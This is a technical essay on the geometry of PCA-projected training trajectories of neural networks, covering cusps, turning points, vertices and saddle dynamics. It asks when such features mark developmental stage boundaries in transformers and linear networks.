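# Cusps, folds and turning points in projected training trajectories as signs of developmental stage boundaries

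## How a training run becomes a curve in the plane

A projected training trajectory is a two- or three-dimensional curve that shows how a neural network's outputs change during training. Researchers record the outputs at many moments of training. They then reduce each record, which can contain millions of numbers, to two or three coordinates using principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The curve usually bends, and it sometimes has sharp points or stretches that look like part of a circle. Some researchers have interpreted these features as signs that the network passed from one stage of learning to another. How well the features support that interpretation depends on how the curve is produced.

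### Checkpoints and output space

Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many thousands of small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of those steps. Anyone with the checkpoint can run the network as it was at that step.

To compare checkpoints, a researcher picks a list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and keeps it the same throughout. Every checkpoint processes the same list. If the network gives m numbers for each input, the whole list gives mn numbers, which go into one long column:

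a(t) = (fₜ(x₁), …, fₜ(xₙ)),

where fₜ is the network at training step t. The column is a single point in a space of mn dimensions, the output space. As training proceeds the point moves, and its path is the training trajectory.

Much of the work on this subject goes back to a February 2024 preprint by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They trained two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One had about 3 million weights and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. At each position in a text, it outputs a number, called a logit, for each of the 5,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a thousand positions would already give five million dimensions. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve small linear regression problems, outputting a single number as its prediction.

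*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the preprint, explains that the trajectory uses outputs instead of the weights in the checkpoint because the aim is to follow behaviour, ideally by tracking the whole function from inputs to outputs. That function lives in a space of infinitely many dimensions, so a fixed list of inputs serves as a practical substitute. If the network rearranges its internal workings but its outputs on the list stay the same, the point in output space does not move. A different list gives a different space, and possibly a different-looking curve.

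The T columns, one per checkpoint, form a matrix A with one row per recorded output. Each row contains a single output's values throughout training.

### From the matrix to a drawing

PCA starts by subtracting the average column ā from every column of A, which gives a centred matrix Ã. Without this step, the first component tends to point from the origin towards the middle of the data, so it reflects where the trajectory sits more than how it moves. Hoogland and colleagues write the covariance as AAᵀ, which is right up to a constant factor if A is already centred.

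Next comes the covariance matrix,

C = (1/T) ÃÃᵀ.

Its entry in row i and column j is positive when outputs i and j tend to be above their averages at the same checkpoints, and negative when one tends to be above its average when the other is below.

The first principal component u₁ is the unit vector along which the checkpoints spread out most, so it maximises uᵀCu. Each later component does the same among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, so Cuₖ = λₖuₖ, where the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the checkpoints along uₖ.

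Each checkpoint then has a coordinate along each component, its PC score:

yₖ(t) = uₖᵀ(a(t) − ā).

For a given k, this is a function of training time. The explained variance of component k is λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Suppose a network outputs one number for each of three inputs, and the correct answer is always 2. It learns the first two inputs together and only then starts learning the third.

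| Checkpoint | Outputs | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −2.02 | 0.43 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.79 | −0.25 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 0) | 0.45 | −0.94 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 1) | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 5 | (2, 2, 2) | 1.42 | 0.81 |

The first component is roughly (0.62, 0.62, 0.48), which is something like overall progress, and it explains 81% of the variance. The second is roughly (−0.34, −0.34, 0.88), which is progress on the third input minus progress on the other two, and it explains the remaining 19%. The first component combines quantities that rise together, and progress on all three inputs rises over the run, so neither component isolates learning the first two inputs or learning the third. A component therefore need not correspond to any one thing the network learned, and Hoogland and colleagues warn that components may have no direct interpretation. The signs are also arbitrary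 because −u₂ is as good an eigenvector as u₂, so it doesn't matter which direction is up in the drawing.

When there are millions of outputs, C is impractical to build. The scores can instead be computed from the much smaller matrix G = (1/T) ÃᵀÃ, which has one row and one column per checkpoint and the same nonzero eigenvalues as C. A hundred checkpoints need only a 100 × 100 matrix, however many outputs there are. If v is a unit eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the scores along the matching component are √(Tλ) times the entries of v. Each entry of G is 1/T times the inner product of two centred columns, which measures how alike the outputs were at two checkpoints. The scores, and therefore the whole curve, depend on the network only through these similarities.

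A PC plot shows one score against another, say y₁(t) on the horizontal axis and y₂(t) on the vertical axis. Neither axis shows training time, so authors usually indicate it with colour. The checkpoints give only separate points. To get a curve with a definite direction and curvature, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each score over time with a Gaussian kernel, a weighted average over neighbouring checkpoints, and studied the smoothed curve.

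The first three principal components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the trajectory's variance in their language model, and 65%, 8% and 5% in their regression model. Both add up to 78%. PCA gives the best three-dimensional picture in the sense that it minimizes total squared error. But squared error gives more weight to large movements of the outputs, and a small movement can matter more to someone studying what the network has learned. The percentage also depends on which components are plotted. For the regression model, a plot of the first two scores captures 73% of the variance and a plot of the second and third captures 13%, though the two plots can look equally substantial.

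### What a stage boundary is

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* defines a stage as a period whose patterns of change, organisation and function differ in kind from those of other periods. A stage boundary is a point in training when one kind of change in the model's behaviour or internal structure gives way to another. The paper also calls this point a milestone, because some structure or behaviour has just finished forming.

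The standard example is the induction head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes an induction head as one that completes repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head favours B the next time A appears. In the small language model of the 2024 preprint, heads in the first layer come to attend to the previous token, and heads in the second layer then use that information to find the earlier A and what followed it. The boundary falls between the period when the first-layer heads begin to form and the period when the second-layer heads do. During the later period, the model gets markedly better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part, which is called in-context learning.

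The change can be fairly sharp. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) describes in-context learning as often rising abruptly during training, with induction heads often forming beforehand. But the date of a boundary depends on what is measured. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads which later became induction heads had begun to work on shared internal channels well before their attention patterns, or the model's outputs, showed any measurable change. Tracking the internal wiring therefore gives an earlier start date than tracking outputs, and a curve in output space can only help find the later date.

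To test whether a bend in the curve falls at a stage boundary, we need to locate the boundary without using the curve. One way is to use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates how degenerate the loss surface (the network's error as a function of its weights) is near a checkpoint. The more ways the weights can shift slightly without changing the error, the lower the LLC. The revised preprint *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places stage boundaries at plateaus in the LLC over training, where it briefly stops rising or falling.

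The February preprint used the LLC to set the stage boundaries and the curve to corroborate them. The revision drops trajectory PCA from its method and instead divides and checks stages using the LLC and measurements of behaviour and structure. The authors expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, so it is probably safer to treat a boundary as a short interval than as an instant.

### Where the idea came from

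In 1957 the biologist Conrad Waddington described a cell's development as a descent through a landscape, from an unspecialised state at the top to a finished cell type at the bottom, with the shape of the ground determining the stages on the way. In a 1972 book, the mathematician René Thom connected the turning moments of such a process with singularities, points where the geometry of a surface or curve degenerates. Hoogland and colleagues started from both ideas and asked whether a network's training has a similar landscape.

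The method came from research on proteins. In 1993 Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen applied PCA to protein motion and called the result essential dynamics. A protein has many atoms, but a few collective movements can account for most of its motion. Hoogland and colleagues borrowed the name for the study of a training trajectory through its leading principal components.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, mentions an early use of PCA on such networks. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used it to follow the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. His curves show how the state changes from one word to the next while the weights stay fixed. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues applied PCA to the training of transformers with up to 13 billion weights.

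Neuroscientists had been drawing curves of this kind from brain recordings. Each coordinate is the firing rate of one neuron, and the activity of the whole population traces a path over a second or so. The 2024 preprint cites a University of Sheffield doctoral thesis on the geometry of such paths, Jimenez Rodriguez (2019), *The shape of the PCA trajectories and the population neural coding* (the university's catalogue dates it 2018; the corrected text is from June 2019). The thesis deals with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, in rats about to move. The recordings covered between 288 and 986 neurons per region, and the first two components explained 84% of the variance in one region and 67% in another.

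Jimenez Rodriguez sorted the points on the curves into five kinds rather than judging the curves by eye: places where the curve nearly stops, sharp turns, places where it is nearly circular, flat stretches, and everything else. The thesis finds the nearly circular places by tracking how the centre of the best-fitting circle moves from point to point along the curve. Hoogland and colleagues applied the same constructions to PC plots of transformers, but also required features to agree across all the plots at once. They called such a feature a form.

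Much of the thesis, though, warns against misreading the curve. Jimenez Rodriguez writes that a sharp turn depends on how the firing patterns of many neurons overlap in time, so most people will usually be wrong when they suppose that some neuron's firing changed just as sharply. PCA also constrains the shape by itself. The thesis shows that random data produces smooth, regular arcs that anyone might mistake for structure. The post that accompanied the preprint similarly cautions that a cusp may be an artefact of the projection and that a random walk gives curves of much the same shape.

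In the toy example above, the second score is lowest at the third checkpoint, exactly where learning passes from the first two inputs to the third. We can check this match because we know all the outputs. For a real network with millions of outputs, we often have only the curve, and a similar dip could come from the network, from PCA, or from the choice of checkpoints and smoothing. When does a feature of the curve carry information about the model?

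## Cusps, turning points, inflections and vertices defined

A turning point occurs where a single PC score stops rising and starts falling. A cusp requires both plotted scores to stop changing at the same moment, while a vertex requires neither to stop. Textbooks such as Bruce and Giblin's *Curves and Singularities*, which Hoogland and colleagues cite for background, give standard mathematical definitions of all three. Hoogland and colleagues define a cusp differently, and their definition excludes the most common kind of cusp.

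Let γ(t) = (x(t), y(t)) be the smoothed curve in a PC plot, where x and y are two PC scores and t is training time. The velocity γ′ = (x′, y′) gives the point's speed and direction across the plot. The second and third derivatives are γ″ and γ‴.

### Turning points

A turning point is a local maximum or minimum of one score. At an ordinary turning point, x′ = 0 and x″ ≠ 0, so the score nearby looks like t² or −t² plus a constant. Singularity theorists call this a fold because the score doubles back over values it has already taken.

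A score can have a zero derivative at a point without turning there. *On vertices of frontals in the Euclidean plane* (Nakatsuyama and Takahashi, 2024) uses a standard classification in which a function has type Aₖ at a point if its first k derivatives are zero there and the next is not. The fold is A₁. A score of type A₂ looks like t³, which levels off and then continues in the same direction, so it has no turning point. A score of type A₃ looks like t⁴, which has a turning point with a flatter bottom than the fold's.

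Turning points depend on the axes. On the parabola γ(t) = (t, 1 − t²), the second coordinate has a turning point at t = 0 and the first has none. Rotating the axes by 45° leaves the curve's shape unchanged, but the coordinates become (1 + t − t²)/√2 and (1 − t − t²)/√2, which have turning points at t = 1/2 and t = −1/2 instead. PCA computes its axes from the whole run, so the timing of a turning point depends partly on checkpoints far from it.

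Changing the speed of motion along a path changes when a turning point occurs, but not where it lies on the path. For example, the highest point of a path is the same however fast someone walks along it.

### Stops and ordinary cusps

In *Classifications of cusps appearing on plane curves*, Matsushita (2024) calls a point on a curve γ singular if γ′ = 0 there and regular otherwise. Near a regular point, the curve is a smooth arc with a definite tangent.

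Whether a point is singular depends on the timing of the motion, and a singular point may not be visible in the drawn curve. For example, γ(t) = (t³, 0) moves right along a straight line and stops for an instant at t = 0, where its velocity (3t², 0) is zero. Replacing t with t³ in the parabola (t, 1 − t²) gives (t³, 1 − t⁶), which traces the same parabola but pauses at the top. In a training run, a learning rate that dropped to zero and rose again could cause a pause like this without any change in what the network was learning.

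At an ordinary cusp the stop is visible. Matsushita gives the test: γ′ = 0 and det(γ″, γ‴) ≠ 0, which means that γ″ and γ‴ are both nonzero and don't lie along the same line. The standard example is γ(t) = (t², t³), for which

γ′(t) = (2t, 3t²), γ″(0) = (2, 0), γ‴(0) = (0, 6).

The velocity is zero at t = 0 and the determinant is 12. The point comes in from the right along the lower arm, stops at the origin and leaves to the right along the upper arm. Its direction of motion reverses, and the two arms share a tangent line at the tip, with no angle between them.

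We can check for this in the score curves. Near an ordinary cusp at t = 0, the velocity is roughly tγ″(0), which changes sign at the cusp. Both scores therefore have a turning point at the same instant, unless the tip points exactly along one of the axes. In that case, one score turns and the other levels off. If one score turns while the other keeps climbing at a steady rate, the plot has no cusp there, however tight the bend looks.

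A corner is a point where the direction jumps by some angle other than 180°. If we join the five checkpoints of the three-input toy network with straight lines, the path has a corner at the third, where it turns through a right angle. Smooth motion almost never produces a corner. When the motion stops, the direction reverses if the first nonzero derivative has even order and stays the same if it has odd order. A turn through any other angle would require every derivative to vanish at once. A corner in a plot is therefore more likely to come from the straight lines between checkpoints, or to be a tight bend that looks sharp at the scale of the plot.

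### Inflections, osculating circles and vertices

The other features concern how closely a curve follows a line or a circle, which mathematicians measure by order of contact. Suppose the line or circle is the set of points where a function F equals c. For a circle, F can be the squared distance from the centre. The contact at t₀ has order at least k if F(γ(t)) − c and its first k − 1 derivatives are zero at t₀, and order exactly k if the k-th derivative is also not zero there. A curve that crosses a line at an angle has contact of order 1 with it, and a curve that is tangent to the line usually has contact of order 2. Some authors count from zero, so Nakatsuyama and Takahashi use "third-order contact" for what Hoogland and colleagues call order 4.

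An inflection is a point where the curve has contact of order 3 or more with its tangent line. The curve (t, t³) has one at t = 0, where it crosses its tangent and starts bending the other way.

For circles, Bruce, Fernandes and Tari (2024), in *On geometric invariants of singular plane curves*, work with the squared distance d(t) = |γ(t) − Q|² from the curve to a possible centre Q. At a regular point that isn't an inflection, each further condition narrows the choice of Q:

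- If d′ = 0, Q lies on the normal, the line through the point at right angles to the curve, and the circle touches the curve.
- If d″ = 0 as well, only one position on the normal remains. The circle centred there is the osculating circle, and its radius is 1/|κ|, where κ = (x′y″ − y′x″)/(x′² + y′²)^(3/2) is the curvature.
- If d‴ = 0 too, the point is a vertex. There is nothing left to adjust by this stage, so most points fail this condition.

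At a vertex, a curve has contact of order 4 or more with its osculating circle, compared with order 3 at a typical point. Bruce and colleagues show that the curvature κ is zero at an inflection and its derivative κ′ is zero at a vertex, so the curvature usually has a local maximum or minimum at a vertex.

The parabola (t, 1 − t²) is a simple example. The squared distance to a centre at (0, 1 − r) is

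t² + (r − t²)² = r² + (1 − 2r)t² + t⁴.

For most values of r, the squared distance from the centre has a t² term, so the circle of radius r only touches the curve. Setting r = 1/2 removes that term and leaves 1/4 + t⁴. The parabola therefore has a vertex at t = 0, with contact of order exactly 4 and the centre of the circle at (0, 1/2). Hoogland and colleagues work through the same example but later misprint the centre as (0, 1), which is the point on the curve at t = 0. Between t = −0.3 and t = 0.3, the moving point sweeps through 72° around the centre while its distance from the centre changes by less than 2%, so it behaves, in their terms, as if it were in orbit.

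The evolute is the curve that the centre of the osculating circle traces as t changes. For this parabola it is (−4t³, 1/2 − 3t²). Its velocity is zero at t = 0, and its second and third derivatives there are (0, −6) and (−24, 0), so the evolute has an ordinary cusp, whose tip points up towards the vertex. Bruce and colleagues state that, in general, the evolute has an ordinary cusp wherever the original curve has a vertex with contact of order exactly 4, as long as that point isn't also an inflection. The original curve bends smoothly at the vertex that produces the cusp.

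The centre of the osculating circle slows to a stop at a vertex, so circles drawn at regular intervals nearly coincide there. To find vertices, Hoogland and colleagues look for these clusters of circles and for cusps in the evolute.

At regular points, inflections and vertices depend only on the curve's shape. Rotating the axes doesn't affect them, and neither does changing the speed of motion along the curve, provided the motion doesn't stop. Bruce, Fernandes and Tari (2025), in *On vertices and inflections of singular plane curves*, note that any stretch or shear preserves inflections, but only shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve vertices.

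This matters for PC plots because the first score usually has a much wider range than the second, and plotting software often scales each axis separately to fill the frame. A circle of radius 1 has curvature 1 everywhere. Doubling its width gives an ellipse with curvature 2 at its left and right ends and 1/4 at its top and bottom. Those four points are isolated vertices created entirely by the scaling. Osculating circles should therefore be computed from the scores in their original units, with the same scale on both axes.

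Vertices are also very common. The curvature is zero at every inflection, so it must reach an extreme between any two inflections. Under the four-vertex theorem, every smooth closed curve that doesn't cross itself has at least four vertices, and Nakatsuyama and Takahashi extend this result to some curves with cusps. A vertex can be the flattest point of an arc instead of the tightest. A vertex in a single PC plot is therefore weak evidence of anything in particular.

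### The 2024 definition of a cusp

Hoogland and colleagues define a cusp singularity as a point where γ′ and γ″ are both zero. The standard cusp (t², t³) does not meet this definition, since γ″(0) = (2, 0).

Most points that pass the test aren't sharp. If the first and second derivatives are zero and the third and fourth are linearly independent, Matsushita's classification gives a curve of the type (t³, t⁴), which is the graph of y = x^(4/3). Its slope passes continuously through zero, so the curve looks like a rounded bend. The straight line with a pause also passes the test.

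| Curve | γ′ at t = 0 | γ″ at t = 0 | What the drawing shows | Ordinary cusp? | Cusp by the 2024 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (t, 1 − t²) | (1, 0) | (0, −2) | smooth bend | no | no |
| (t², t³) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | sharp point | yes | no |
| (t³, t⁴) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | rounded bend | no | yes |
| (t³, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | straight line | no | yes |

In practice, Hoogland and colleagues looked for sharp points where the tangent direction jumps. An ordinary cusp fits that description, so correcting the definition needn't change which points they found.

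The same condition appears in their Lemma B.3. It says that a curve has contact of order 4 with one of its own points, treated as a circle of radius zero, if and only if γ′ and γ″ are both zero there. We can check this by expanding the squared distance. Put the point at the origin and the time at t = 0, and write γ(t) = at + bt² + ct³ + …, where a, b and c are vectors with a = γ′(0) and b = γ″(0)/2. Then

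|γ(t)|² = |a|²t² + 2(a·b)t³ + (|b|² + 2a·c)t⁴ + …

Contact of order at least 4 requires the t² and t³ terms to vanish. The t² term vanishes only if a = 0. Then a·b = 0 for any b, so the t³ term vanishes too, and zero velocity is enough. The expansion then starts with |b|²t⁴, so the order is exactly 4 if γ″ ≠ 0. If γ″ = 0 as well, the t⁵ term also vanishes and the order is at least 6. Taken literally, the lemma's condition excludes every point where the order is exactly 4.

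The mistake is an extra equation in the proof. Contact of order k = 4 means that the squared distance and its first three derivatives vanish. The proof rewrites these conditions in terms of (γ − Q)·γ′, where Q is the fixed point γ(t₀). This is half the first derivative of the squared distance, so only it and its first two derivatives need to vanish. The proof gives this range correctly, as i ≤ k − 2, but then lists equations for i = 1, 2 and 3. The last one is

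3γ′·γ‴ + 3γ″·γ″ + γ‴·γ′ = 0.

When γ′ = 0, this condition forces γ″ = 0. But it constrains the fourth derivative of the squared distance, so it belongs to contact of order 5.

The correction helps Hoogland and colleagues, who want to treat cusps as limiting cases of vertices so that a cusp in one PC plot and vertices in the others can belong to the same form. The ordinary cusp qualifies as a limiting case only once the extra equation is removed from the printed lemma.

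To see why the limiting circle has radius zero, take the circles through the origin, x² + y² + 2Bx + 2Cy = 0, and substitute the cusp (t², t³). The left side becomes

2Bt² + 2Ct³ + t⁴ + t⁶.

Most of these circles have contact of order 2 with the cusp. Those with B = 0 and C ≠ 0 have contact of order 3. Contact of order 4 occurs only when B = C = 0, where the equation becomes x² + y² = 0 and the circle is a single point. Bruce and colleagues get the same result for the ordinary cusp as part of a general theorem about singular curves.

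For small nonzero ε, the curve (t², t³ + εt) is close to the cusp, but its velocity is never zero. It has a vertex at t = 0, where the osculating circle has radius ε²/2. At ε = 0.1 the radius is 0.005, so the vertex would probably look like a sharp point in any ordinary plot. As ε goes to zero, so does the radius, and the curve becomes the ordinary cusp.

Contact of order 4 with the point itself doesn't prove that there is a cusp, though, because any stop produces contact of at least that order. The straight line with a pause has |γ|² = t⁶, which is order 6. Bruce and colleagues accept that, by their definition, every singular point is both an inflection and a vertex. Establishing a cusp also requires checking that det(γ″, γ‴) ≠ 0.

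Other mathematicians don't count ordinary cusps as vertices. Nakatsuyama and Takahashi define a vertex as a point where the evolute has zero speed, and Matsushita shows that the evolute's speed isn't zero at an ordinary cusp. For example, the evolute of (t², t³) is (−t² − 9t⁴/2, 4t/3 + 4t³), which passes through the cusp at nonzero speed. Nakatsuyama and Takahashi give the example of the nephroid, a kidney-shaped curve with two ordinary cusps, which by their definition has two vertices, neither of them at a cusp. The definition is a matter of convention, but it affects the search, because someone who looks only for sharp points on the evolute will miss the ordinary cusps of the original curve.

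### Other meanings of "singularity" and "cusp"

The words "fold" and "cusp" also appear in Thom's catastrophe theory, which studies how the minima and maxima of a potential change as a control parameter varies. A potential is a function whose minima are the stable states of a system. *Preferential attachment during the evolution of a potential energy landscape* (2007) describes the two most common changes. In a fold, a minimum and a maximum meet and disappear. In a cusp, two maxima and the minimum between them merge into a single maximum, or two minima and the maximum between them merge into a single minimum.

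The cusp catastrophe is named after a curve in the space of its control parameters. Its potential is V(s) = s⁴/4 + ps²/2 + qs, where s is the state of the system and p and q are the controls. The number of stationary points changes between three and one when (p, q) crosses the curve 4p³ + 27q² = 0. We can write that curve as p = −3t², q = 2t³, which is an ordinary cusp.

*Sandscapes* (2026) uses a control plane of this sort in a model where units differentiate into three types. Its two axes measure how strongly the system inhibits two of the types relative to the third. Raising the inhibition of one type far enough, while holding the other constant, removes that type's stable state. The axes of a PC plot, by contrast, summarize the network's outputs. A cusp in the plot doesn't show that a minimum of some potential has disappeared. To show that, a researcher would have to identify the potential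 and its controls.

Singular learning theory, the source of the LLC, uses "singularity" for a property of the loss surface. A minimum is non-degenerate if the loss rises quadratically in every direction around it, and degenerate otherwise. The LLC measures degeneracy by how fast the volume of nearby weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε approaches zero. This volume shrinks roughly like ε to the power of the LLC. For a non-degenerate minimum with d free weights, the LLC is d/2.

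*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) works out some non-degenerate cases in a small network. Solutions in which the weights form a regular polygon with c = 5, 6 or 7 corners have an LLC of (3c − 1)/2, so the pentagon's is 7. An example of a degenerate case is the two-weight loss w₁²w₂², which is zero along both axes. These two lines of perfect solutions cross at the origin, which is a singularity of the set of solutions and has an LLC of 1/2. By comparison, the loss w₁² + w₂² is a bowl with an LLC of 1.

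In this third meaning, which is the one used in *Almost all learning machines are singular*, a network is singular because of how its weights determine its outputs. The preprint's current version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), cites that paper. This meaning doesn't refer to motion or to a moment in training, so a singular network's PC plot may be smooth throughout. If a sharp point in the plot coincides with a plateau in the LLC, that is an empirical finding, and the shared vocabulary gives no reason to expect it.

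## Why a change of stage might bend the trajectory

The equations of training give a reason to expect bends at stage boundaries, at least in some networks. The best understood case is a path that passes close to a critical point of the loss L, where the gradient is zero and training would stop. Theorists usually study this case in gradient flow, an idealised form of training with vanishingly small steps, in which the weights θ follow θ′ = −∇L(θ).

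### Passing a saddle

A saddle is a critical point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The simplest example is L = (x² − y²)/2, whose gradient flow is

x′ = −x, y′ = y.

The solutions are x = x₀e⁻ᵗ and y = y₀eᵗ. Their product stays at its starting value c, so the path is the hyperbola xy = c. If c is small, the point comes in almost along the x-axis, turns near the origin and leaves almost along the y-axis.

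The velocity is (−x, y), so the speed is √(x² + y²), which is also the distance r from the saddle. Since x² + y² = (x − y)² + 2c, the speed is lowest when x = y = √c, where it equals √(2c). Since x″ = x and y″ = y, the curvature formula gives

|κ| = |−xy − yx|/r³ = 2c/r³.

The radius of the osculating circle is therefore r³/(2c). Where r is smallest, the path is slowest and also most tightly curved, with a radius of (2c)^(3/2)/(2c) = √(2c).

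A trajectory that passes closer to the saddle moves more slowly, because the gradient shrinks towards zero there. It also turns more sharply, because the turn takes the same time however close the pass, and a slower point covers less distance in that time. At the closest point, the direction of motion rotates at speed divided by radius of curvature, which is 1 radian per unit of time for every c. Travelling from (1, c) to (c, 1) takes ln(1/c) units of time. With c = 0.01, the smallest radius and lowest speed are both 0.14, and the journey takes 4.6 units of time. With c = 0.0001, they are both 0.014 and the journey takes 9.2, with the extra time spent on a slow approach and departure.

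The closest point is a vertex, since the curvature has a maximum there. It isn't an ordinary cusp, because the speed never reaches zero and the direction turns through about 90° instead of reversing. Neither x nor y has a turning point, because x falls and y rises throughout. But for a path with two equal arms, PCA would choose axes at 45° to the x and y axes, and the score (x + y)/√2 has a minimum at the closest point.

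Real saddles have many directions with different rates, so a path needn't turn most sharply exactly when it moves most slowly, but the general behaviour is similar. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Focus and Dilution* that a path starting at a small distance ε from a saddle follows the linear equations for a time of order log(1/ε). If one unstable direction grows faster than all the others, the path lines up with it.

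All this happens in the weights, whereas the training trajectory records outputs. Outputs slow down when the weights do, but they can turn at a different angle. If the directions the weights move in before and after the turn affect the outputs in similar ways, a right-angle turn in the weights becomes a slight bend in the outputs.

Gradient flow also can't stop and restart, because the weights stay fixed once the gradient is zero. If the fixed list contains the training inputs, the outputs can't pause either, because the loss falls at the rate |∇L|² and can't fall unless the outputs change. An exact cusp in a PC plot of such a run would have to come from projecting or smoothing the curve.

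### Modes learned one after another

Saddles matter for stages because some networks pass one each time they finish learning something. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this for linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between. The network as a whole is equivalent to a single matrix, but its training equations are nonlinear because the weights multiply each other.

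Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and target outputs into modes, using the singular value decomposition. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly they go together. For a network with two weight matrices, uncorrelated inputs and starting weights aligned with the modes, the learned amount m of each mode obeys

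τm′ = 2m(s − m),

where τ is one over the learning rate. The amount is stationary at 0 and at s. In between it follows an S-shaped curve,

m(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/m₀),

where m₀ is the starting amount. Going from ε to within ε of s takes (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so a mode twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

Suppose there are two modes, with s₁ > s₂, and both start near zero. If the first finishes before the second gets going, the path in the (m₁, m₂) plane is

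(0, 0) → (s₁, 0) → (s₁, s₂).

The corner at (s₁, 0) is a saddle. With x = s₁ − m₁ and y = m₂, the equations near the corner become τx′ = −2s₁x and τy′ = 2s₂y, which is the earlier example with unequal rates. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, the two modes move the outputs in perpendicular directions. The training trajectory then lies in a plane, and the PC plot shows its true shape, apart from a rotation or reflection.

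However, the second mode starts growing before the first is fully learned. While small, it grows like m₀·exp(2s₂t/τ), and the first mode is half learned at about t = (τ/2s₁) ln(s₁/m₀). Putting that time into the growth formula with s₁ = 1 gives m₂ ≈ m₀^(1 − s₂). This overlap rounds the corner by lifting the path off the axis before the path gets there. The table gives exact solutions for s₁ = 1.

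| Strength s₂ | Starting amount m₀ | Share of mode 2 learned when mode 1 is half learned | Closest distance to the corner (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.2% | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 17% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.000001 | 22% | 0.45 |
| 1 | any | 50% | 0.71 (straight line) |

With s₂ = 0.5, m₀ = 0.000001 and τ = 1, the first mode is 90% learned at t = 8.0 and the second is 10% learned at t = 10.9. The path passes closest to the corner between these two times, at t = 9.3, so the bend is a good marker of when the stage boundary occurs. If the two modes are equally strong, the path doesn't bend. The corner is sharp only if m₀ is small and the modes differ clearly in strength.

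The formula assumes a carefully chosen start, but random starts behave much the same. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that with random initial weights of size ε, the weaker directions are still of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the strongest has grown to ordinary size. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) finds that a network whose modes start at size ρ stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that doesn't depend on ρ.

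Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that when a deeper linear network starts with very small weights, the whole training run goes from saddle to saddle, and the rank of the learned matrix rises along the way. They proved only the first step, from the origin to a saddle of rank one. They also trained a four-layer network to fit a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 and projected the path of its weights onto a plane. The path started at the saddle at the origin and passed two more, and the loss plateaued at each of the three.

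Saxe and colleagues checked their curves against a nonlinear tanh network trained on 32 inputs with 1,000 output features each. They found that the modes rose in a similar order and with a similar shape, but warn that the match probably depends on the problem. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that their language model learns modes in this way during its first stage, when it learns which token tends to follow which.

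### Plateaus in transformers

Attention heads can produce plateaus in another way. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding a head with zero weights doesn't change a network's outputs, and that the gradient on the new head is also zero. The best solution with one head is therefore a critical point, usually a saddle, of a network with many heads.

In a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax function, the size v of a small head grows roughly as v′ = v². If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the larger reaches 1 at t = 49, when the smaller is still about 0.02. One head grows large while the rest barely change, and the process repeats with the next head. Adding heads makes the starting sizes more closely spaced, and in simulations this shortened the plateaus. Adding units to a linear network had little effect on the plateaus. If the same holds in practice, models with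 more heads should have rounder corners in their trajectories.

The data also affect the order in which features are learned. In a related attention model, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) derives the growth equation τv′ = λ²v² for a feature whose eigenvalue in the data is λ, so features with large eigenvalues tend to be learned first.

Chen and colleagues get closest to a real transformer. They analysed one layer with softmax attention, trained to predict the next token in random sequences where one token is more common than the rest. With small starting weights, the stages go as follows:

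1. The embedding and output weights grow along a single direction fixed by the token frequencies. The attention weights stay tiny because the gradient on them vanishes at the origin.
2. The path approaches a critical point where the model predicts the overall token frequencies, whatever the input. Here the embedding and output weights settle while the attention weights have an unstable direction, so the path turns towards attention.
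3. Attention focuses on the common token, and then the embeddings readjust and weaken that focus.
4. Progress stalls near another critical point until small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens open up a new direction, which starts the next cycle.

The turn in step 2 is the kind of corner the saddle argument predicts, and it marks a real change of stage. Chen and colleagues also trained models on WikiText and TinyStories, two collections of ordinary text, and reported the same stages and cycles.

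A network can still change considerably during a plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers that learn algorithmic tasks abruptly after a long flat period. During the plateau, the models often found a partial solution and tended to repeat tokens in their outputs, while their attention slowly moved towards the right pattern. Intervening directly on attention changed the length of the plateau. The repetition also appeared early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of large language models, which suggests it isn't confined to toy tasks.

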